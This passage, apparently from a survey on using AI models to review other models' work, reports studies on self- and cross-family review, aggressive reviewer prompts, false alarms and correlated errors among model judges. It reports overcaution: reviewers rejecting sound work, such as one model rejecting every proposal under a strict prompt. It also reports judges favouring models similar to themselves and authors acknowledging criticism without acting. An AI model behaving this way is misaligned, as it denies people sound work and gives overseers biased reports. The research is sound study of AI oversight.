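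Self-review gave the smallest gains, and review by a model from a different family gave the largest. To find out why, Lu and colleagues converted the models' written solutions into lists of numbers and compared them to measure how similar each pair of models was. Reviewers accepted wrong answers more often the more similar they were to the author. A plausible reason is that a model tends to accept reasoning like its own, even when that reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

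In the formula, *c* falls as author and reviewer become more alike, so the reviewer accepts more wrong answers and the accepted answers become less reliable. If the reviewer accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, 1 − *c* equals 1 − *f* and the gain is zero. However, similarity was only correlated with lower gains, so other differences between the models may have contributed.

Some models may also gain little from self-review because they already check their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from reviewing their answers afterwards.

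Gains were larger for mathematics and logic than for factual recall. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking an obscure fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it. All nine sets had fixed questions and a way to check the answers, so they cannot show whether a reviewer from a different model family is better at noticing that a question is wrong.

A different model also has to be capable. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), three models from other developers reviewed the same 30 pieces that Claude had written for the earlier experiment. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3%, not significantly above the 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had an F1 of 24.0%. Claude did best on code, and GPT-5.4 did best on the tutorials.

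The two stronger reviewers found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of that advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model. The other developers' models also raised their own kind of false alarm, objecting in 136 cases, by Song's automated count, that a feature or tool specific to the author model did not exist.

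### Revising or replacing rejected work

Catching more errors does not always produce better final answers. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each. Three models then each reviewed all 100 solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini was given the criticism and revised the solution once.

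| | No review | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 52% | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Catch rate | – | 85% | 56% | 4% |
| False alarm rate | – | 35% | 2% | 0% |
| Wrong answers made right | – | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answers made wrong | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted answers that were right | – | 34 of 41 | 51 of 72 | 52 of 98 |

(The last row follows from Tanveer's counts of right, wrong and rejected answers.)

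Review by gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy by 12 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The six-point rise from self-review was not significant, and neither was the difference between the two reviewers. Llama was also from a different model family, but its reviews changed none of the final answers and doubled the number of tokens used.

Gemini rejected 18 of its own 52 correct answers, which is much harsher than studies of self-preference might suggest. A model that favours its own answers when ranking them may still be too severe when looking for faults. One of the rejected answers was 17, the correct number of circles in a geometry problem. The reviewer used an irrelevant theorem to argue that the number must be smaller, and the author changed its answer to 7.

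Tanveer showed all reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution because of a limit on one provider's service, so they could not check the early steps of long solutions. Even then, 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b were cut off and unreadable. Tanveer counted these as acceptances, so the model's true catch rate may be higher than 56%. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a different model family from the effect of a different level of ability.

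With one revision per rejected answer, gpt-oss-20b had a better result than self-review, but self-review did better in the last row of the table. Of the answers that self-review accepted, 83% were right, compared with 71% for gpt-oss-20b. By the measure that Lu and colleagues use, the gains were 31 points for self-review and 19 for gpt-oss-20b. Self-review rejected many good answers but accepted only seven wrong ones, whereas gpt-oss-20b accepted 21.

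Which reviewer is better may therefore depend on what happens to rejected work. If the author revises it, a false alarm can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a reviewer that rarely raises false alarms has an advantage. If the pipeline discards rejected work and asks for a new attempt, a false alarm mostly wastes time, so it matters more that the reviewer accepts few wrong answers. If every new attempt had the same chance of acceptance, self-review in this example would need about 2.4 attempts per accepted answer and gpt-oss-20b about 1.4.

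This is an inference from one small set of counts. Tanveer did not test replacement, and on problems that the author cannot solve, repeated attempts would only give the reviewer more wrong answers to accept. The 16 unreadable reviews add more doubt. Of the 56 answers that gpt-oss-20b actually accepted, the number that were right could range from 35 (63%), if all 16 answers with unreadable reviews were right, to 51 (91%), if all 16 were wrong. The higher figure would beat self-review.

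### From detection to correction

After a reviewer correctly rejects an answer, the author still has to act on the criticism and then find a better answer. Nilayam and colleagues studied the second step in five models, using both self-review and debate between copies of a model. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the method. They call this "detection without correction", but they counted an error as detected only if the answer changed, so these figures leave out correct criticisms that the author ignored.

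Review can raise accuracy even when a high share of the revised answers are wrong. In Tanveer's experiment, the author model changed 24 answers after review by gpt-oss-20b, and 12 of them were still wrong. Accuracy rose by 12 points because all 24 had been wrong before the review. After self-review, 26 of the 35 changed answers were wrong, including three that had been right before. To judge a review step, a team needs to know how many wrong answers it corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

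The first step is *critique uptake*, which means acting on the criticism. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured it in two designs on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. The first design was a pipeline with a planner, an author and a separate reviewer, whose comments went to the author as advice. The second was a group discussion in which three copies of the model worked on one shared answer and all had to approve it.

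| | Separate reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct answers left alone after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was right more often, but the author usually kept its answer. The group acted on nearly every useful criticism and scored four points higher, using about 50% more tokens. It acted on more criticism partly because its rules prevented it from submitting an answer that any member still opposed. The comparison therefore tests two complete designs, not separation alone, but it does show that giving the reviewer its own role can make its advice easier to ignore.

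Yang and colleagues tried two ways to make the author attend more closely to criticism. When they required it to acknowledge each criticism, uptake fell to 17.5% and final accuracy to 82.5%. The author could acknowledge a criticism without changing its answer. When they placed the criticism among the material the author was working from, accuracy rose to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline. Uptake was only 22.7%, lower than in the original, so greater uptake cannot explain the improvement.

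Accepting more of the reviewer's criticism is also risky when the reviewer is often wrong. In Tanveer's experiment, self-review raised 18 false alarms. The author kept its correct answer after 15 of them and switched to a wrong one after the other three. If it had switched to a wrong answer all 18 times, final accuracy would have been 43%, nine points lower than with no review.

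## Does telling a reviewer to attack the work help?

Many review prompts cast the model as a devil's advocate, or tell it to reject anything that is not clearly good, in the hope of overcoming a tendency to approve. Such instructions can make the reviewer stricter, so that it flags more work of every kind, but they can also make it better at telling flawed work from sound work. Both changes raise the catch rate, so a higher catch rate alone doesn't show which has happened.

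### Stricter or better

Suppose a team adds "assume that this report is wrong" to the prompt of the reviewer in the earlier example, which then catches 47 of the 50 flawed reports instead of 40. Whether the new prompt is an improvement depends on the sound reports. The last two rows of this table are invented outcomes:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are right | Average score | d′ |
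|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 73% | 85% | 2.12 |
| Stricter | 94% | 30% | 51% | 82% | 2.08 |
| Better | 94% | 10% | 76% | 92% | 2.84 |

The average score is the mean of the share of flawed reports caught and the share of sound reports passed. A reviewer would score 50% by rejecting every report or by tossing a coin.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to notice something from their readiness to report it. The theory treats a reviewer as if it gave each piece of work a suspicion score and flagged everything above a threshold. The scores of sound work form one bell curve and those of flawed work another, and d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the two peaks:

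d′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged, which is roughly what happened with the stricter reviewer. The average score is easier to read, but it can rise just because a badly placed threshold has moved to a better position.

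By this measure, self-review in Tanveer's mathematics experiment was worse than review by gpt-oss-20b at telling wrong answers from right ones, although it caught more of the wrong ones. Its d′ was 1.45, against 2.23 for gpt-oss-20b, but the second figure is rough because it rests on a single false alarm.

Prompts seem to act mainly on the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes models judging whether texts came from an AI. Changes designed to make one answer more likely moved the threshold in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, but changed d′ in only three.

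A reviewer can also become stricter without being asked to. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on checking restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations broke one of the user's criteria, and the evidence was always in the text the models were given. The researchers varied how much the assistant wrote about the checks it had supposedly made. The catch rate was already 99.3% without any such account, so a stricter reviewer could catch almost nothing more. As the account grew more detailed, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% in the most affected model, while two Claude models barely changed. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described reduced the problem but did not remove it.

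### An aggressive prompt on 1,099 research proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt telling the reviewer to attack research plans in machine learning. The study began with 35,209 papers submitted from 2022 to 2026 to ICLR, a leading conference in the field. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, but not its results.

The labels came from the conference's reviewers, who score every paper for soundness. Ho and colleagues kept only papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed. They labelled a proposal strong if its paper's average soundness score was 3 or more and weak if it was 2 or less, and dropped the papers in between. This left 641 strong and 458 weak proposals.

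Twelve models then judged every proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a step-by-step justification and a verdict of high or low rigour. The aggressive prompt told the model to act as a strict senior reviewer, listed faults to penalise, and made "low" the default verdict, including when information was incomplete or ambiguous.

| | Standard: weak caught | Standard: strong approved | Average | Aggressive: weak caught | Aggressive: strong approved | Average |
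|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 69.6% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 94.8% | 66.0% | 94.4% | 18.8% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 62.7% | 72.2% | 66.4% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7% | 98.1% | 58.9% | 76.4% | 60.4% | 68.4% |

(The averages follow from the published rates.)

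Under the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals. The aggressive prompt cut this to 19.9%, but it also cut the share of strong proposals that the models recognised from 91.8% to 36.2%. A test using only weak proposals would have missed this second drop. The average of the recall rates for weak and strong proposals barely changed, from 58.9% to 58.2%, because the models made fewer errors on weak proposals but more on strong ones.

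The aggressive prompt affected individual models very differently. GPT-5.4 had the best average under the standard prompt but rejected all 1,099 proposals under the aggressive one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash improved by 6.6 and 9.5 points.

Even these two gains look like a change of threshold. Opus's d′ fell from 1.33 to 1.01, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 1.22 to 0.98. This does not prove that they became worse at telling the proposals apart, because the formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. But both models had approved nearly everything under the standard prompt, so almost any push towards rejection would have raised their averages. The aggressive prompt moved Opus to about where GPT-5.4 had been under the standard prompt.

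A model that is already strict has less room to become stricter. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and its smaller version rated conference papers lower than human reviewers did, while models from the Gemini, Qwen and Llama families rated them higher. Initial strictness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 started only a little stricter than Opus and then rejected more than four-fifths of the strong proposals.

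### Checks on the labels

The conference's reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, so some of the "weak" papers may have had good plans. Ho and colleagues therefore recruited 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, one researcher per proposal. Against these labels, the share of weak proposals caught rose from 35.2% to 85.0%, and the share of strong ones approved fell from 91.1% to 32.5%. The average of the two shares fell from about 63% to 59%. Opus no longer improved (67.7% before, 67.8% after), and Gemini 3 Flash gained about three points.

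Ho and colleagues nevertheless report better overall performance under the aggressive prompt on this subset, because their summary score, Macro F1, rose from 48.9 to 56.5. Macro F1 depends on the share of proposals that are unsound, which the experts had put at roughly three-quarters. When most of the work is bad, a strict reviewer is right more often, even if it cannot tell good work from bad.

With the aggressive prompt, the models rejected 61.3% of the papers that the conference had singled out for a talk or a spotlight, close to the 63.8% rejection rate for all "strong" proposals. If the rejections had reflected real flaws that the conference's reviewers had missed, the models should have rejected far fewer of the singled-out papers.

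In another test, Ho and colleagues planted severe flaws in 100 strong proposals by replacing the datasets and metrics with ones from a different field, so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model could evidently detect a glaring mismatch without rejecting everything else, so an attacking prompt can do little to improve detection of flaws that severe.

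The models had more trouble with subtler faults, and sometimes identified them without acting on them. One weak proposal was for a speech-processing model that would need less computation, but the plan included no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 identified this as an important omission and still rated the proposal highly. A stricter prompt could help if it made the model give more weight to that gap, but making "low" the default verdict gives more weight to every gap, including trivial ones.

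### Reviewers that already reject too much

Model reviewers tend to be lenient with proposals that have no results, but they are often harsh on code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on hardware designs written as code, drawn from 114 pairs of one correct and one buggy version. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false alarm rates ran from 2% to 59%. Telling these 11 to attack the work could have caught at most another 3.5% of the bugs, while risking false alarms on a much larger share of the correct designs.

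Changing the order of the answer helped. The default format put the verdict before the reason, and in 15 responses a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite one in its reasoning. When Mahmud put the reason first and asked the models to trace the logic step by step, the accuracy of three weaker models rose by 11 to 16 points, mostly through fewer false alarms. GPT-4.1 went from 70% to 86%. If signal detection theory describes the model well, a change in threshold alone could have raised its accuracy only to about 83%, so at least part of the gain looks like better discrimination. Asking the models to trace the logic after the verdict did not help.

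Mahmud also examined the reasons given for correct rejections. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them. Rejecting work for the wrong reason helps little in a pipeline where the author revises. If a hostile reviewer rejected the charity's report because the figures had no margin of error, the author would add one and continue to count bookings.

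Just asking a reviewer for more output can make it stricter. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain each rejection and propose a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found a much smaller effect. With Farrag's corrected labels, the longer prompt raised the false alarm rate from 3.7% to 5.9% and lowered the share of missed bugs from 1.0% to 0.8%. It also produced a fix that passed the tests in 93.1% of correct rejections.

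Correcting the labels mattered a great deal, because some of the rejections counted as reviewer errors were right. The original study's checking code had never run the tests for one large set of programs, and Farrag found defects in 79 programs that were still labeled "correct" after a first audit. A team testing a prompt that tells the reviewer to attack the work should therefore check a sample of the false alarms before blaming the prompt.

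Some instructions give the reviewer a task without changing its default verdict. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), adding one sentence that told the model to verify the paper roughly doubled the share of planted errors that two models detected. Whether the models got better at telling errors from sound passages depends on how many sound passages they also flagged.

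Strictness causes more problems in a mature product, where most of the work is sound. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education. Real failures had become so rare that even a 1% false alarm rate produced more false alarms than real failures. The company made the prompts less strict and kept a pool of severe failures to check that the judges still flagged them.

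### Attacking reviewers in a full pipeline

In these experiments the reviewer only delivered a verdict. *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026) let attacking reviewers change the work. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote technical documents, which two reviewers then criticized. One was instructed, as a "devil's advocate", to challenge design decisions and suggest both additions and removals. The other, a "proposal destroyer", looked for ways the system could crash or lose data. When DeepSeek rejected a suggestion, another of the three models decided the dispute. DeepSeek revised the document over two rounds.

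Zhou and colleagues compared this pipeline with DeepSeek working alone and with a one-reviewer version. They ran each arrangement five times on each of five tasks, for 75 runs in all. A model scored every document out of 50. The average was 23.8 for DeepSeek alone, 24.7 with one reviewer and 26.2 with two, so the full pipeline scored 10.1% higher than DeepSeek alone.

| Task | Change in score, full pipeline against author alone |
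|---|---|
| Security audit | +27.6% |
| Code generation | +20.8% |
| Architecture design | +15.6% |
| Proposal review | −0.8% |
| Requirements analysis | −7.5% |

Review may have lowered scores on requirements analysis because the reviewers pressed the author to cut, when the task called for a design that covered every requirement on a list. They suggested, for example, dropping a real-time sentiment analysis module that the design needed. Documents became 17% shorter on average, and their completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. Zhou and colleagues then rewrote the prompt so that the devil's advocate looked for missing requirements. This narrowed the gap, but the author alone still did better.

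A reviewer told to attack the work can introduce an error of direction as well as miss one, because cutting a required part makes the work fit the request less well. Zhou and colleagues say the reviewers received the text of the proposal. If the reviewers did not also have the requirements, they had no way to know which parts were compulsory.

The gains in the table are less certain than they appear. Both scoring models had taken part in the pipeline, so neither was a disinterested judge, and no person scored the documents. The main scorer, DeepSeek, had written both the reviewed and unreviewed documents, so a simple preference for its own work would not explain the gain. The second scorer, MiMo, was one of the reviewers. Its scores rose by only 2.7%, from 29.4 to 30.2, which was not statistically significant.

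The reviewers also saw at most 3,000 characters of each document, about a page, so they may have attacked a component without seeing the passage that justified it, or asked for safeguards the document already contained. The experiment had only one "completeness" task, repeated five times, which is weak support for a general rule about which tasks suffer.

The experiment did not test the same reviewers with a neutral prompt, so it cannot separate the effect of the hostile wording from that of two extra models and two rounds of revision, which together cost seven times as much as the author model alone. Zhou and colleagues argue that the hostile wording was critical, because a reviewer asked to "improve" a design might only add to it.

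### Assigned and sincere dissent

Committees used devil's advocates to stop a group from settling too early on a shared view long before anyone prompted a model to play that role. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested the practice by comparing people who faced a sincere dissenter with people who faced someone assigned to argue the opposing side.

In a book excerpt published by Spirituality & Health, *how to make the best decisions* (2018), Nemeth reports that people who faced a sincere dissenter thought more about the issue and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the position they already held. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), varied whether the group knew what the advocate really believed and whether that belief matched the assigned role. Sincere dissent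 did better than every version of the devil's advocate role.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people who must argue for something they do not believe can produce superficial objections. This may be part of the problem with asking a person to play devil's advocate. The paper also cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played that role for human teams and improved their decisions under some conditions.

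Models do not seem to have quite the same difficulty. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded four models' answers to 145 moral and opinion questions, then had the models argue for and against those answers. The models persuaded a judge more often when they argued for their own earlier answer, but a second judge, also a model, rated their arguments against that answer as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no correct answers, so neither result shows whether assigning a model to argue against an answer helps a judge reach the truth.

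The findings about people apply only partly to AI models. Nemeth measured how dissent affected the thinking of the people who heard it, not how many faults anyone found. Her listeners could discount an objection because they knew that somebody had been told to make it. An author model may receive a list of faults with no indication that the reviewer was told to attack, so it may give a forced objection more weight than a person would. The role also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will keep objecting, as the false consensus in Qiu and Gill's experiment showed.

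When a sincere dissenter objects, the objection is evidence that something may be wrong, because the dissenter could have agreed. An advocate who must object whatever the merits gives no such evidence, so the listener has to judge the argument itself. GPT-5.4 under the aggressive prompt was an extreme case. It rejected every proposal, so its rejections gave no information about any of them.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that a closer substitute for real dissent is to spend several days writing a serious case that your own decision is wrong, then answer questions about it. A pipeline could imitate this by having a reviewer write the best case against the work and a judge, free to approve the work, decide whether that case holds. This is an inference from research on people, so it would need the same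 test as any other prompt. In the charity's case, the judge should reject the report that counts bookings and pass one that opens with the caveat that nobody can tell from the records how many people got vaccinated.

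## How much does each extra reviewer add?

In the earlier example of the "any flag" rule, three independent reviewers who each miss 40% of errors together miss 6.4%. A fourth reviewer would cut that to 2.6%, and ten would miss about one error in ten thousand. Real panels do much worse, because an error that one reviewer misses is often hard for the others to catch too.

### Two reviewers

The correlation between two reviewers' misses, written *ρ*, is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. If the first reviewer misses a share *p*₁ of the errors and the second a share *p*₂, then

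share both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

This rearranges the definition of correlation. The first term is the share that both reviewers would miss if they were independent, and the second is the extra overlap in what they miss.

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.25, the share that both miss is 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.22, or 22%, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. The second reviewer catches 60% of all errors but only 45% of those the first one missed, and only the errors the first one missed matter when deciding whether to add a second.

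### Three or more reviewers

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the share of errors that all of them miss. In the example, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 4% to 22%. The third reviewer catches most of what the first two both missed if the share is 4%, and none of it if the share is 22%.

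In one of Chen's models of shared failure, a share *π* of the errors is invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses any other error with probability *α*. Then *n* reviewers all miss a share *π* + (1 − *π*)*α*ⁿ of the errors. To match the example, *π* must be one-seventh and *α* 0.3.

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot | False alarm rate |
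|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 22% | 19% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 16.6% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 14.5% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 14.3% | 65.1% |

(The last column assumes that each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound work, independently of the others, and that the team acts on any flag.)

With the blind spot, going from three reviewers to five catches another 2.1% of the errors and wrongly flags another 13.9% of the sound work. False alarms may also be correlated, and would then rise more slowly. But adding reviewers cannot bring the miss rate below 14.3%.

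Chen found signs of such a blind spot when 67 models answered 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Seventeen problems are too few to estimate the gap precisely. The question format also mattered. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right when the models could choose from a list of answers. When they had to write their own answers, all of them failed on ten questions. These models were solving problems rather than reviewing work, but a reviewer usually has to find faults without a list to choose from too.

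### Effective votes

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges each give a score with variance *σ*², and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*. The average of *m* independent scores has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

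As the number of judges *n* grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.25, three judges are equivalent to two independent votes, ten are equivalent to 3.1, and no panel can exceed four.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models at the same average correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar sets of items, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

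All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and chose many items on which those people had disagreed. Some of the shared answers counted as wrong may therefore be defensible readings that most people did not choose.

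The number of effective votes describes the noise in an average, so it can't replace the joint miss rate. In the blind-spot example, the panel is worth almost four votes, but its joint miss rate is more than five times the 2.6% (0.4⁴) expected from four independent reviewers.

### Independently written programs

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago in safety-critical software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs from one specification, and the system runs the programs side by side and follows the majority. The expected gain in reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes.

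*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

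Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, when a computer's rounding can change the result. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom can't explain them.

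Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and several former students argued that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own later experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, which quite different faults can cause. As far as they could find, nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independent failure. They said they had rejected independence for only one problem and had never claimed that N-version programming was useless.

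By their account, a NASA-led group then repeated the test on 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published that work in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), and their co-authors included both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly. Two other NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

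In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reran the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Their agents produced 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

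Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 for groups of three that decided by majority vote. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so the benefit was much smaller for a typical program. Voting among three programs can correct a mistake that only one of them makes, but if two make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one.

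### How alike are models' errors?

Researchers have measured the overlap between language models' errors in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, the average was 60%, while picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% for random picks. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random picks would.

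Models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same developer or were similar in size. Accurate models also agreed on more of their errors than weak ones did, even across developers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, that model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

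Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from all the questions, including those that one or both models got right. The difficulty is that two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. They therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

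Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would choose the same option, based on the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Errors in an answer key could contribute, since two strong models that both give the right answer would count as sharing a mistake. The study also covers only multiple-choice tests. In a separate test, all nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted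 for accuracy.

An invented case shows how far apart these measures can be. Two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Each gets 20 wrong, and they are both wrong on 8. The results depend on how many of those 8 shared errors are the same wrong answer:

| Measure | Same wrong answer on 4 of the 8 | Same wrong answer on all 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 50% | 100% |
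| Chance-adjusted similarity (Goel and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(The similarity figures treat each model as certain of its answer.)

Only the correlation belongs in the formula for joint misses. The 60% that Kim and colleagues report is not the share of the first reviewer's misses that a second reviewer also misses.

Improving models can also miss fewer errors together even as their errors become more similar. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, compared with 22% in the first example, where the correlation was half as high. But the second reviewer adds less, because the errors that only it catches make up 8% of all errors instead of 18%.

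### Better reviewers or more different ones

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) separated these two effects in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They asked 15 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) to judge the same claims true or false, and counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. This is the joint miss rate from the formula above, applied to false claims.

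Each model's verdict was read in two ways, from its ordinary yes-or-no answer and from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. When both methods accepted the same share of claims, pairs of answers made the same error in 13.3% of possible cases and pairs of probes in 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate. The part of this joint miss rate expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation was 0.25 between answers and 0.28 between probes.

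Pairing probes from different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint miss rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the joint miss rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn far more by testing the pair it plans to use than by checking who developed the models.

The formula makes this less surprising. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.25, both miss 22% of errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.15 reduces that to 19.6%. Keeping the correlation at 0.25 and lowering each reviewer's miss rate to 35% reduces it to 17.9%.

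Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from using a model from another family, but their reviewer checked a solution that the other model had written. Two models judging a fixed claim are more like two members of a panel. A different family may therefore matter more when choosing a model to review another's work than when adding a second reviewer, though neither study tested that comparison.

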